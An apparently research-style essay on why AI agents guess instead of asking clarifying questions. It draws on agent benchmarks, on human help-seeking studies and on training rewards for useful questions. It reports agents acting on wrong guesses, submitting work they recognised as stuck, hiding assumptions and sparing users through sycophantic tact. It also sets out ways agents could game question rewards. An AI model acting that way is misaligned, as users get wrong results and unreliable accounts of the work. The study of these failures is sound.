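Some evidence suggests that agents don't notice gaps. Trinh and colleagues had a model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. When agents could ask questions, the model attributed 84% of GPT-5.4's reasoning failures on database tasks to false beliefs, compared with 51% of Claude Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4 tended to choose a wrong definition or column and proceed confidently. But an agent that noticed a gap and picked an interpretation without saying so would leave a similar record. The classifying model's labels were largely consistent when it repeated the work, but people only spot-checked them.

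In AM-Bench, agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to spot. Both findings are what one would expect if agents often fail to notice gaps, because a vague phrase can look like an instruction. But an ambiguous goal is also easier to guess. Agents succeeded with 25% of ambiguous goals and 12.5% of missing ones, so even an agent that noticed both gaps would have more reason to ask about the missing goal.

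Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target of an action became less certain, but the increase was not consistent as the intended action became vaguer. In Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 asked in 30% of runs when the action was clearest and 63% at the third of four levels of vagueness, but only 50% at the vaguest level. They suggest that an uncertain target leads to an obvious question, because the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user means. A vague intention gives it nothing so specific to ask, so it may detect a problem without being able to turn it into a question.

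The agents often acted even when the target was uncertain. When the prompt fully identified the target, they did exactly the right thing in 68% of the runs in which they acted. When several candidates fitted the description equally well, this fell to 9%, and in 75% they acted on something other than the intended target. In the logs, agents inferred a plausible target from their surroundings. They could inspect the other candidates, so it seems unlikely that they always overlooked the ambiguity.

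The evidence that Claude in particular notices gaps and carries on is weaker than it first appears. Trinh and colleagues report that in 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's "alignment" failures, a category for pursuing the wrong objective or making things up, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. That was nine of 20 database runs, all without the asking tool, so Claude could only submit something or give up. With the tool, there were eight such runs out of 20 for Claude, 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex, and 11 of 35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These numbers are too small to establish a difference between the models, but all three sometimes submitted work despite signs that it was wrong.

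The experiment with the busy executive is better evidence that models sometimes hold back questions. Changing the description of the user gave Sonnet 4.5 no new information about the tasks, yet it asked the waiting user more than twice as many questions as the executive. It must have been able to ask the executive many of those questions too. Claude Sonnet 4's ability to identify incomplete reports also suggests this, as does Su and Cardie's finding that models recognised most ambiguous questions but seldom asked about them. In each case, though, the prompt may have made the model look for gaps that it would otherwise have missed.

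Harnesses can't explain all of the guessing. Every model in HiL-Bench had the same tool in the same harness, but GPT-5.4 asked fewer than half as many questions as Claude. In OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek V4 in only 1.7%. Agents also sometimes stop without asking. Huang and colleagues closely examined 141 runs of GLM-5.3 in Codex with missing goals. The model left the task unfinished without breaking a constraint in 112 of them, and asked for information in only 55 of those 112.

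### Questions in real use

Tests with planted gaps can't show how often agents in real use guess when they should ask. Anthropic's figures on how often Claude Code stops to ask don't show this either, because they leave out the cases in which it should have asked but didn't. Such cases may be common, since many of the coding sessions that Liu and colleagues examined began with incomplete instructions.

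Anthropic has also reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts, which Ji and colleagues cite as evidence of pressure to interrupt users less. When a user approves a prompt, the agent does what it was already going to do, so at most 7% of the prompts changed its next action. The prompts could still be worthwhile if the refused actions would have done serious damage, but people who approve nearly everything may stop reading the prompts carefully. Most of these prompts come from rules in the harness about which actions need approval, and they don't fill gaps in the request. An agent can therefore interrupt people too often for permission while asking too little about what they want.

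### What follows about incentives

None of these studies compares versions of the same model trained under different incentives to ask. Trinh and colleagues describe the models' failure patterns as "baked in by training", and Ji and colleagues write that rewards for completing tasks encourage agents to act. Both claims are plausible, but neither group tested them. Trinh and colleagues did train a smaller model to ask better questions. Their result shows that the skill can be taught, but it doesn't explain why other models lack it.

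Some of the results are what we would expect from models trained on pass-or-fail rewards. By the ask-or-guess rule, an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the setting was contained and 64.0% when a mistake could spread through a shared or live system. A reward that is zero for every failure, harmful or not, gives models no incentive to learn to distinguish the two. The models also may not have taken the wording as a sign of danger, since the files and tools were the same in both cases.

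Sonnet 4.5's reluctance to ask on software tasks also fits the claim about incentives, since these tasks are well suited to outcome rewards. But software projects contain more clues. With no user to ask, Sonnet passed 79% of the incomplete software tasks, compared with 39% of those from MCP-Atlas. A sensible agent would therefore have asked less on the software tasks even if its training had never penalised questions.

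Differences between models are harder to explain if public benchmarks are the main cause of guessing. Leading developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet on the software tasks in *LHAW*, Gemini 3 Flash never asked and GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs. If artificial penalties for asking explain much of the guessing, they must differ greatly between developers' training, or some developers must already be doing something to offset them.

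## How the incentives compare with a newcomer's embarrassment

None of the agent studies so far changed only the penalty for asking. Psychologists have come closer with people, by giving them the same task in private and in front of observers and counting how often they asked for information. Observers can make asking embarrassing without making it take longer.

### What a question can cost a newcomer

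The sociologist Erving Goffman's 1955 essay "On Face-Work", reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (1967), is about the trouble people take to avoid looking foolish. He argues that in any encounter, a person's words and manner express a view of the situation and of themselves, which he calls a line. Face is "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through that line. A person keeps face only as long as other people go along with the claim. When something contradicts the claim, the person is likely to feel ashamed and may fear that others will be less considerate of their feelings in future.

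Suppose a manager asks a newcomer for the number of quick pit stops, and the newcomer nods. The nod implies that they know what "quick" means at the firm. Asking a minute later would be slightly awkward. By the next morning, asking would also reveal that the nod was misleading. Goffman observes that people base their later responses on how someone first presents themselves, which makes that presentation hard to change. Asking can therefore become more embarrassing overnight, although answering still takes half a minute.

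Goffman also describes people avoiding any topic that might contradict the line they are maintaining. By that logic, the newcomer would choose the 25-second threshold without asking and then leave it out of the report, because the manager might ask where it came from.

*Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize* (Ashford and Northcraft, 1992) summarises a similar argument that Ashford and Cummings made about the workplace in 1983. Employees may avoid asking how well they are doing because asking reveals that they need to know, and observers might take that need as a sign of weakness, uncertainty or low self-confidence.

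In *Seeking Help in Times of Need*, Lee argues that asking for help makes people look incompetent, dependent and inferior to the helper. Her example is Perkin-Elmer, the company that made the mirror for the Hubble space telescope. It brought back a retired optical designer, Roderic Scott, to advise the project, but when he knocked on the polishing room door, the technicians turned up the radio and kept him out. As tests revealed more serious flaws, the lead engineer further restricted access to the results. The telescope went into space with a faulty mirror. Lee sees the secrecy as an attempt to keep looking competent, although there may have been other motives, such as avoiding delays.

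Newcomers can also find things out without asking openly. Miller and Jablin (1991), in *Information Seeking During Organizational Entry*, proposed a model of the tactics newcomers use and what influences them. *An experimental study of newcomers' information seeking behaviors during organizational entry* found five tactics: asking openly, asking indirectly, going to a third party, observing, and testing, which means trying something to see how people react. Newcomers chose among them based partly on the social risk. Embarrassment may therefore lead a newcomer to get the same information in a slower or less reliable way.

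Embarrassment doesn't always stop newcomers from asking. Morrison (1993), in *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs. They got technical information mainly by asking, mostly their supervisors, and other kinds mainly by observing. The meaning of "quick" in a database query is arguably technical, so a real newcomer might well ask about it.

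### Asking in front of observers

Ashford and Northcraft had 67 students play a manager dealing with ten office memos on a computer. After choosing a response to each memo, a student could request feedback on that choice or move on. Some students worked alone in a cubicle. Others sat between two observers, with a large screen behind them showing everything on their computer except the feedback, so the observers could see when a student asked for feedback but not what it said.

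In one version, the students heard that the observers were there to find out what kind of person each student was. In another, they heard that one observer was learning to run the study and the other was there in case of technical problems. The researchers also varied what students believed was normal by showing them a summary of an earlier participant's session. In one group's summary, that participant had supposedly requested feedback on nine memos, and in another's, on one. The experimenter described this number as typical. A third group's summary left out the number of requests.

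The table gives the average number of requests, out of a possible ten.

| What students learned about others | Alone | Observed but not judged | Observed and judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others rarely asked | 3.75 | 2.80 | 1.50 |
| Nothing | 7.60 | 5.20 | 3.95 |
| Others usually asked | 7.88 | 6.40 | 5.51 |

Students in front of judges made about half as many requests as those who were alone, when neither group knew what others did. Learning that others usually asked raised the number in front of judges to 5.51, still 30% below the number for students who had the same information and worked alone. The researchers had expected a norm of frequent asking to remove the audience's effect, but they found no significant evidence that it did. With only about seven students in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

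Students in front of observers also reported more nervousness about asking, and the more nervous students asked less. Ashford and Northcraft conclude that nervousness explains why the observers mattered, which is a stronger conclusion than their figures support. When they accounted for nervousness and general anxiety about the task, the estimated effect of the observers was no longer statistically significant, but it shrank by only about a third. The students also rated their nervousness after the task, so some may have used it to explain to themselves why they had asked so little.

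The information about other participants seems to have worked differently, as guidance on how often to ask. It had no significant effect on students' nervousness, and its effect on requests hardly weakened when the researchers accounted for nervousness. An agent can also follow such guidance, so this part of the result could apply to an agent whether or not it has feelings.

These effects may be larger or smaller for newcomers. The students asked for feedback after they had chosen a response, so asking couldn't improve that response, and a bad choice harmed nobody. A newcomer who asks before starting work has more to gain, but also has to keep working with the same colleagues afterward.

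Newcomers may be wrong to fear that asking makes them look incompetent. In a second study, 312 managers thought better of a colleague with a superior record when he asked for feedback than when he asked for a copy of an article, though asking for feedback didn't improve their opinion of a colleague with an average record. But Rosette, Mueller and Lebel (2015) cite earlier research suggesting that people who seek help can seem less competent. A newcomer can't easily tell which reaction to expect.

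### What the people who could help misjudge

Experienced colleagues may wonder why the newcomer didn't just ask. Bohns and Flynn (2010), in *Why Didn't You Just Ask?*, found that potential helpers overestimated how many people would ask them for help. At the start of a semester, business students who had volunteered as peer advisers expected an average of 12.6 students to come to them for help, but 7.6 came. Teaching assistants expected 17.8 and got 14.7.

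These errors could have had many causes, including ordinary optimism, so the researchers randomly assigned 232 people to imagine the same situations as a helper, as someone who needed help, or as a neutral observer. Helpers rated a request for help as more likely than those needing help did (4.02 against 3.44 on a seven-point scale). They also expected asking to feel less awkward (an average of 3.77 against 4.14), and this difference accounted for part of the difference in likelihood.

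Another of their experiments tested what people infer when few others ask for help. In it, 148 people imagined being either a struggling student or a volunteer helper, then divided support between a rarely used help programme and a popular one. Those who imagined being helpers were less likely to see embarrassment as the reason for the low use than those who imagined being students (2.77 against 3.34), and were more inclined to fund the popular programme.

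A developer could make a similar mistake with an agent. An agent that has learned to guess would use its tool for asking the user questions as rarely as one that had no need to ask, so the developer might conclude that users' requests are usually complete and remove the tool.

In the experiments in *If you need help, just ask* (2008), people underestimated by as much as 50% how likely others were to agree to a direct request for help. Zhao and Epley argue in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* that underestimating other people's goodwill can keep someone from asking. A newcomer may therefore guess instead of asking because they expect a refusal that is unlikely.

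### A forecast and a habit

The ask-or-guess rule can describe the newcomer too. Write k for the loss of standing that the newcomer expects from asking, measured on the same scale as the value of the result. If the newcomer cares about the result as much as the firm does, they will ask only when

(s − p)(1 + L) > c + k.

This is the agent's rule, with k in place of the artificial cost a. In the earlier example, where p = 0.6, s = 0.95, L = 0 and c = 0.05, a newcomer will guess if they expect to lose more than 0.30 from the embarrassment of asking. Suppose they expect to lose 0.40, but their colleagues would hardly care and the true loss would be 0.10. Asking would have been worth 0.80 and guessing 0.60, so the mistaken forecast leaves them 0.20 worse off.

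The resemblance is weaker once the agent is in use. The newcomer predicts the penalty for asking, k, each time they consider a question, and a better prediction can change their decision immediately. An agent can avoid asking without predicting any penalty. If questions earned less reward during training, the model learned to ask less, and it can keep that habit even with users who would gladly answer.

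| | Newcomer | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the cost | Colleagues who judge the question, or the newcomer's own fear that they will | Developers, through their choice of tasks, graders, harnesses and raters |
| Whether anyone feels it | Yes, as nervousness or shame | The explanation doesn't require any feeling |
| How it affects the decision | As a forecast before each question | As a habit learned from past rewards |
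| Who bears the harm of a wrong guess | The firm and its customers, and the newcomer if someone finds out | Mainly the user |
| Whether it depends on an audience | Strongly | It can persist without one |
| How it changes with experience | A kind answer can correct the forecast, but higher status can make asking harder | The underlying habit stays until someone trains the model again |
| What reduces it | Reassurance, privacy, and seeing others ask | Different training, although instructions and the harness can offset some of it |

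A newcomer's fear of embarrassment can also be a reason to ask. If the manager later discovers that the count used the wrong threshold, the newcomer will look worse than if they had asked at the start. A wrong guess lowers an agent's score only if the grader catches it, and in ordinary use there may be no score at all. The risk of discovery could therefore keep a newcomer from guessing in cases where an agent has no deterrent.

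A newcomer who asks a question and gets a friendly answer learns that they overestimated the embarrassment, but they miss that experience if they keep quiet. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because a model that rarely asks has few chances to learn that asking can increase its reward. The newcomer can overcome the problem more easily, since one good experience, or watching a colleague ask, may be enough. A friendly answer may lead an agent to ask more within the same conversation, but it doesn't change the model for the next user.

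Asking doesn't necessarily get easier as people settle in. The accountants in Morrison's survey sought information in much the same way throughout their first six months. According to Lee, leaders and other high-status people ask for help less than their juniors, because they have power to lose if they look incompetent. A newcomer's question also reveals less than a senior colleague's, because people already assume the newcomer knows less.

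Both the newcomer and the agent can give a confident number that hides a gap in their knowledge, but their reasons may differ. An embarrassed newcomer knows that they don't know what "quick" means, while an agent may not have noticed the problem, as Trinh and colleagues found in many of GPT-5.4's failures. Embarrassment would also give the newcomer a motive to conceal the 25-second threshold, whereas a penalty on questions gives an agent no reason to hide its assumption. An agent that doesn't ask but reports "I counted stops under 25 seconds" isn't acting like someone covering up ignorance. If it hides the assumption as well, the cause could be ratings that penalize any sign of doubt.

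### What might do the work of reassurance

Bohns and Flynn tested how 131 students responded to a memo encouraging new employees to consult a mentor. One version admitted that this could feel awkward and invited them to come "without being concerned about appearing foolish or incompetent". The other said that a mentor's guidance would help them be productive. Students who imagined being new employees expected more requests after the reassuring memo (rated 5.37 out of seven) than after the practical one (4.67). Among those who imagined being mentors, the ratings did not differ significantly between the two memos.

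Nobody in this experiment had to ask for help, so it measured which memo people thought would work. Whitaker (2007) found a similar pattern in actual workplaces. In a study of 170 pairs of employees and supervisors, employees who saw their workplace as supportive of feedback sought more of it. The support may have encouraged them to ask, or people who asked often may have come to see their workplace as more supportive.

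Lee also recommends that leaders ask for help openly, so that others see it as acceptable, and that firms let people get help from their peers instead of only from superiors. A newcomer who could ask the colleague at the next desk what "quick" means would need less reassurance.

It's unclear how telling an agent that nobody will think it foolish would help, since the agent may not expect to look foolish in the first place. The message could still work as an instruction, because models learn to follow prompts. A clearer instruction would specify which missing information justifies a question and when to proceed on an assumption. It would resemble the information about other participants that led Ashford and Northcraft's students to ask more, though it didn't make them less nervous.

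Models respond to such instructions, but unevenly. Sonnet 4.5 asked more questions when Pu and colleagues described a user waiting to answer. The instruction that Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 made it ask many more questions but didn't improve their timing.

These results suggest the comparison is limited. An embarrassed newcomer usually knows what they want to ask, so reassurance can get them to ask it. An agent that hasn't noticed that information is missing, or can't turn that gap into a question, needs to learn what to ask. Telling it to ask more may produce irrelevant questions.

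The harness can get an agent's question answered, which reassurance can't do. If asking a question ends the run, the penalty in that harness is real, and the agent would be wrong to believe a prompt that said otherwise. But the large differences between models in the same harness suggest that delivering questions won't necessarily undo a habit of guessing learned in training. Developers would still have to change the rewards or the training tasks to remove the source of that habit.

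### Whether models copy human face-saving

Models might also have learned to guess by training on human writing, before any reward penalised them for asking questions. People write reports and emails that hide their doubts, partly to look competent. A model trained to predict such text could learn to sound equally sure without having anything that corresponds to embarrassment.

Written text is a poor record of face-saving. When someone guesses instead of asking, the text contains only the guess, which a model can't easily tell apart from a statement by someone who knew the answer. Public writing also contains many questions, especially on internet forums, where people often ask strangers. Goffman notes that people are freer to risk humiliation in front of those they won't deal with again. Training on this text could therefore encourage questions as well as suppress them.

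A model might copy the wording of an embarrassed question without asking any less often. In *Verbal strategies for seeking help in organizations*, Lee (1999) drew on politeness theory to study how people phrase requests for help, and found that they used more verbal strategies under collectivist norms. An agent that opens a question with an apology may have picked up this politeness from text, so we can't tell from the apology whether it held back other questions.

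A developer could adapt the student experiment to look for copied face-saving. The developer would give an agent the same incomplete tasks and the same tool for asking questions, and change only one sentence of the prompt. That sentence would tell the agent that nobody will read its questions, that someone will read them, or that someone will use them to judge its competence. The user's time and the quality of the answers would stay the same. If the agent asked less when told it would be judged, it would be reproducing the human pattern, although it might also take the sentence as a hint to ask less.

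Repeating the test on copies of the model saved at different stages of training would help locate the source of the drop in questions. If the drop already appeared when the model had only learned to predict text, that would suggest imitation of human writing. If it first appeared after reinforcement learning, that would point to rewards. A drop that first appeared between those stages, when the model learns to imitate example replies, would be harder to interpret, because the examples might include too few incomplete questions. Tülu became less cautious at this middle stage. All the copies would need the same practice with the tool before taking the test.

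### Protecting the user's face

Goffman distinguishes saving one's own face from protecting the face of others. The difference matters for agents because a clarifying question can also embarrass the user by implying that their instructions were careless. Asking about a contradiction, like the one in the HiL-Bench request about Californian schools, means pointing out a mistake.

Tactful people often let such mistakes pass. Goffman describes deliberately vague replies, given so that "the others' face is preserved even if their welfare is not". Social sycophancy in language models includes this kind of excessive tact. A model could learn this tact from preference ratings if raters disliked replies that made them feel they had been unclear. *Dataset Featurization* reports lower scores for replies that imply a misunderstanding, but those scores are only ambiguous evidence of this.

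A model that had learned to spare users embarrassment should ask less often about contradictions in their requests than about facts they had no reason to mention, even when both gaps were equally easy to notice and equally important. It should also ask more readily when it can take the blame, for example by saying it may have misread the request. A general penalty on asking would reduce both kinds of question equally. If the model avoided only questions that might embarrass the user, rewarding it for asking more could produce many extra questions about harmless details and still none about the user's mistakes.

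## Training methods that reward useful questions

A developer could make an agent ask more by rewarding every question, but the agent would soon learn to ask needless ones. The reward has to depend on whether a question helped, which is hard to measure during training. Researchers have tried several measures, but with most of them the agent can still get the reward without helping the user.

### Rating a question by the answer it leads to

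Ratings of single replies can go wrong because the rater never sees what a question leads to. The obvious fix is to let the conversation continue before rating the reply. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* does this for short factual questions that people typed into Google. Annotators often read the same question differently and gave different answers, so the researchers treat each answer as belonging to a separate simulated user.

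The model writes six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer. For each question, a second model simulates each user in turn. Given the answer that user expects, it replies to the question, and the system uses the reply to produce a final answer. The question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. The direct answer's score is the share of users who expected that answer.

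Suppose two users ask who won the football championship, and one means American football while the other means soccer. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores at most 0.5. Asking which sport they mean can satisfy both and score 1. If both users meant the same sport, asking and a correct direct answer would both score 1. The researchers break ties in favour of answering, so a question wins only if it improves the result for at least one user. They then use the winning and losing responses as preference pairs for DPO.

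The researchers trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared this look-ahead method with training on the scores of an ordinary reward model, which had learned from ratings of single replies. They report that looking ahead raised F1, which measures how well the system's answers matched those users expected, by 4 to 5 points. For Llama 2, F1 rose from 28.3 to 32.8.

Both versions asked a question every time, so the ratings only determined which questions the model learned to ask. The result suggests that an ordinary reward model is poor at telling useful questions from useless ones, but it doesn't show whether such a model scores answering above asking.

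Another version could choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, it asked 56% of the time and reached an F1 of 24.3, compared with about 21 for a model that always answered. It made the right choice 61.9% of the time, against 60.1% and 57.7% for two earlier methods. Answering directly counted as the right choice only if the question was clear and the model's answer would have been correct.

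The same version agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% for random choice, while one of the earlier methods reached 59.0%. Low agreement isn't necessarily a flaw, because finding out which reading the user meant won't help if the model can't answer correctly under any of them.

Some of the benefit of asking may have come from help that real users can't give. Llama 2's F1 on unambiguous questions was about 25 when it answered directly and 38 when it asked first. The simulated user had the expected answer, and although the researchers rejected replies that included it, other replies could still contain hints. Real people who ask a factual question know what they mean but usually don't know the answer. A model could therefore earn this reward by asking questions that draw out hints. Apart from the tie rule, the reward also doesn't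 penalize asking, so a question that helps one user in five scores higher than a direct answer, even if it annoys the other four.

CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards replies for their effects further ahead in the conversation. A simulated user continues the conversation several times from each possible reply, and the reward depends on how well those continuations turn out, minus a penalty for length. A question can therefore earn credit for an effect several turns later, but lose some if it only prolongs the conversation. Acikgoz and colleagues point out that this setup is general and doesn't require the model to use tools or carry out tasks as an agent would.

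### Paying for each useful question

Looking ahead takes a lot of computation for agents, because finding out whether a question helped can mean running an entire programming task. Scoring the questions themselves takes less computation.

Trinh and colleagues did this with Qwen3 32B, an open model, on HiL-Bench's tasks with planted gaps. The model earned a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of the gaps it had asked about, but nothing for passing the task.

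On a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 plus 0.25 for coverage, or 0.55 in total. One useful question therefore offsets the penalties for five useless ones, and asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a new gap is above about 15%. This low threshold favors agents that ask speculative questions.

Trinh and colleagues designed these rewards as a substitute for Ask-F1, their combined measure of relevance and coverage, but the two can rank agents differently. An agent that finds two of the four gaps with two questions earns a reward of 1.1 and an Ask-F1 of 67%. An agent that finds all four but also asks ten irrelevant questions earns 1.2 and an Ask-F1 of 44%. The second agent is arguably preferable because only it could pass the task, but its user would have to deal with 14 questions.

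The model trained on 120 tasks from one domain, either databases or software, and was tested on 30 new tasks. Its questions became more relevant and asked about more of the missing information. It also passed more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on passing. Training in either domain improved its questions in the other, though by less than training in the same domain. With 30 test tasks, one extra pass changes the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain.

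Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, rather than rules specific to databases or software. The transfer between these domains supports this. But every HiL-Bench task has three to five gaps, so the model could have learned to assume that something is always missing, which would also transfer. It can't have learned only to ask more, because its questions also became more relevant. Testing it on tasks with no gaps would show whether it also learned when not to ask.

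The HiL-Bench tool rejects irrelevant questions, so the agent gets immediate feedback on whether it asked about the right thing. A polite person would answer many of them anyway, and the agent might never learn that it was wasting their time.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) based their reward on evidence about which missing facts matter. They removed different kinds of information from reports of programming problems, had an agent attempt 700 of the incomplete versions, and estimated how much each kind contributed to the agent's success. Details of the error, such as the message the program printed, seemed to matter most, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They then trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only asks questions, and asks them all before a separate coding agent starts work.

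CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores, applied in order. If its questions do badly enough on one score, they earn nothing. Each score blocks a way of gaming the ones after it:

- The first score penalises questions whose answers are already in the report. Without it, the model could read that a build fails with exit code 1 and ask what the exit code was. The user can always answer such a question, so it would do well on answerability.
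- The second penalises repeated and generic questions. Otherwise the model could ask for version numbers and a reproducible example every time, whatever the problem was.
- The third rewards questions that the user can answer, which rules out asking about the internal workings of the software.
- The fourth gives more credit for the kinds of information that contributed most to success.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested the result on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 playing a user who had the full version.

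| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed, full report supplied | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's questions recovered three quarters of the performance lost to missing information. It solved only three more tasks in 250 than GPT-5, but it asked about 40% fewer questions. Each of its questions added 4.8 percentage points to the share of tasks solved, compared with 2.6 for each of GPT-5's.

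It is less clear why the reward worked. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues dropped the score for answerability, the agent solved only 24.4% of the tasks, and they conclude that unanswerable questions hurt the agent's performance. But the share of questions the user could answer barely changed, falling from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano had the same 34% share and asked twice as many questions, yet 29.6% of the tasks were solved. Something else probably changed in the version without this score, or results may vary a lot between training runs.

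A count of questions also doesn't measure how much work each one creates. The answerable requests that Vijayvargiya and colleagues recommend include a software version number and a ten-line script that reproduces the problem. The first might take a user ten seconds and the second half an hour, but each counts as one question. A model could therefore appear to ask less by replacing several easy questions with one laborious request. Tests with the simulated user can't measure this extra work, because the simulated user only copies answers out of the full report. It also can't rerun the program to find something the report left out, as a real user could.

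In SpeakRL, Acikgoz and colleagues instead use a judge model to reward questions that seem relevant, clear, specific and likely to move the task forward. The reward also depends on whether the model being trained marks its reasoning and its question in the right format. Although there is no reward for completing the task, the success rate on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about bookings and similar tasks, rose from 25.6% to 46.2%. A model trained this way could still learn to write questions that score well but don't get useful answers.

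### Paying for what the answer reveals

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, ran into this problem when they tried a judge's ratings as an alternative to their own reward. Their reward measures how much the user's reply helps a model predict what the user wants:

reward = (1/n) × [ln P(goal, after the reply) − ln P(goal, before the question)].

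Here P is the probability the model gives to a written statement of the user's true goal, and n is the statement's length in tokens, the words and parts of words that models process. If a reply raises the typical probability of each token from 0.3 to 0.4, the reward for the question is ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. The reward for not asking is zero, and a useless question can get a negative reward because irrelevant text in the conversation can make the goal harder to predict.

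A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward follows a customer-service agent's work in tau-bench and can ask a question after the agent uses a tool. Across five agents, it raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked more than twice as many questions, and success fell slightly, to 23.0%. Most of the improvement came from 50 airline tasks, a domain absent from the training, where each agent completed on average fewer than three additional tasks.

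At least one of these agents, Qwen3-8B, could have gained little from asking even perfect questions. It succeeded on 15.4% of the tasks without asking questions and on only 18% when the researchers told it everything the user wanted, so missing information wasn't its main problem.

When Deng and colleagues used a judge's opinion of each question as the reward, Qwen3-8B did as well on retail tasks as it did with their own method. But on airline tasks, its success rate was 8.0%, compared with 14.3% when no questions were asked. Acikgoz and colleagues had better results with a judge on different tasks, so this method doesn't always fail. Still, the airline result shows that questions that look good to a judge can make an agent perform worse.

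If a model is rewarded for information gain and the simulated user reveals the whole goal in reply to any question, "Can you tell me more?" earns as much reward as a precise question. Deng and colleagues therefore told their simulated user to reveal information only in response to specific, relevant questions. This solved the problem in training, but real people often volunteer useful details in reply to a vague question. A model trained with the stricter user might never learn that an open question is sometimes the easiest one to answer.

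In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the model being trained also supplied the probabilities, so the measure changed during training. Li and colleagues taught a model to clarify questions about financial documents, and used a frozen copy of it to score how much each reply raised the probability of the correct answer. When the model scored itself as it trained, it asked for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% with the frozen copy, and its final answers were much less accurate.

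Information gain can only reward questions that the model asks, and a model may ask too rarely to learn from the results. Li and colleagues therefore added a reward for deciding correctly when to ask. The model gained 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and lost 0.3 for answering one without asking. It also lost 0.3 for asking about a clear question, and neither gained nor lost anything for answering one directly.

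| Rewards added to the reward for the final answer | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Score for final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Bonus for when to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The bonus had by far the larger effect on how often the model asked. On an ambiguous question, asking earned 0.6 more reward than not asking, whether or not the answer helped. In the ask-or-guess rule, this is an artificial cost of −0.6. Information gain did more to improve the quality of the questions, because it rewarded only those that drew a useful reply.

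The bonus also led the model to ask some unnecessary questions. With both rewards, it asked for clarification on 26% of clear questions. If 16% of the test questions were ambiguous and the rest were clear, as in the full dataset, about three in five of the conversations in which it asked for clarification didn't need it. The bonus also requires someone to label each training question as ambiguous or clear, which is much harder for a software project than for a short question about a table.

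Some of the model's attempts at clarification failed because it wrote both the question and a plausible reply without waiting for the user, or restated the request without asking anything. These failures were about twice as common without the bonus.

### Telling the model what a question costs

A fixed bonus or penalty teaches one habit for every user, but people differ in how much they mind questions. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the price of a question into the prompt and trained the model to respond to it. The reward for a conversation is

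accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer.

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. In training, α was 0, 2 or 20 points and β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5 points. The model could guess, hedge or ask a question first. Under this reward, it should ask if the reply will raise its expected accuracy by more than α. In the earlier example, an answer raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.95, a gain of 35 points, so the model should ask even when α is 20.

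In self-play, one copy of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, played the assistant and another played a user with a particular meaning in mind. The researchers ran many conversations for each request and found which strategy had the highest average reward under each pair of penalties. They trained the assistant on the best conversations that used that strategy, then repeated the process with the improved assistant.

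After training, the model asked for clarification less often as the penalty for asking rose, and it adjusted smoothly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Before training, it didn't respond sensibly to the penalty, and on general factual questions it even asked more when the penalty was higher. Training lowered the average rate of asking on those questions, from 67% to 40% when they were ambiguous, but raised it from 18% to 43% on financial questions, where the untrained model rarely asked.

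This is close to a direct test of whether a penalty in the reward can make a model guess. The requests and the simulated user stayed the same, and the model asked fewer questions when the penalty was larger. The experiment shows that penalizing questions in training can teach a model to ask less, but not that ordinary training penalizes them. The prompt here also stated the penalty, whereas a model trained where nobody replies would have to learn the habit from training alone.

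Accuracy also rose on clear requests, from 70 to 80 on the financial questions, so the model had learned to answer better as well as to choose when to ask. Better answering probably explains part of the improvement on ambiguous requests.

The reward penalizes words in the final answer, but the penalty for a question is the same regardless of its length. A model could exploit this by packing several questions into one, and it has a reason to do so because Berant and colleagues allowed only one question per conversation. The reward also treats every wrong answer alike, so it would need an additional term for errors that do lasting damage. Someone also has to set the penalty for asking a question. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring it from a user's preferences or feedback, which they leave for future work.

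### The argument from assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues developed a formal argument in 2016 that an agent needs no special bonus to ask questions. They called the setting cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. In this game, a person and an agent receive the same payoff, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The agent starts with a probability for each goal the person might have.

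If the agent guesses, it has to choose one action for all the possible goals, and it can expect

the highest value, over all actions, of the average payoff across goals.

If it asks and learns the goal, it can choose the best action for each one, and it can expect

the average, across goals, of the highest payoff for each goal, minus the cost of asking.

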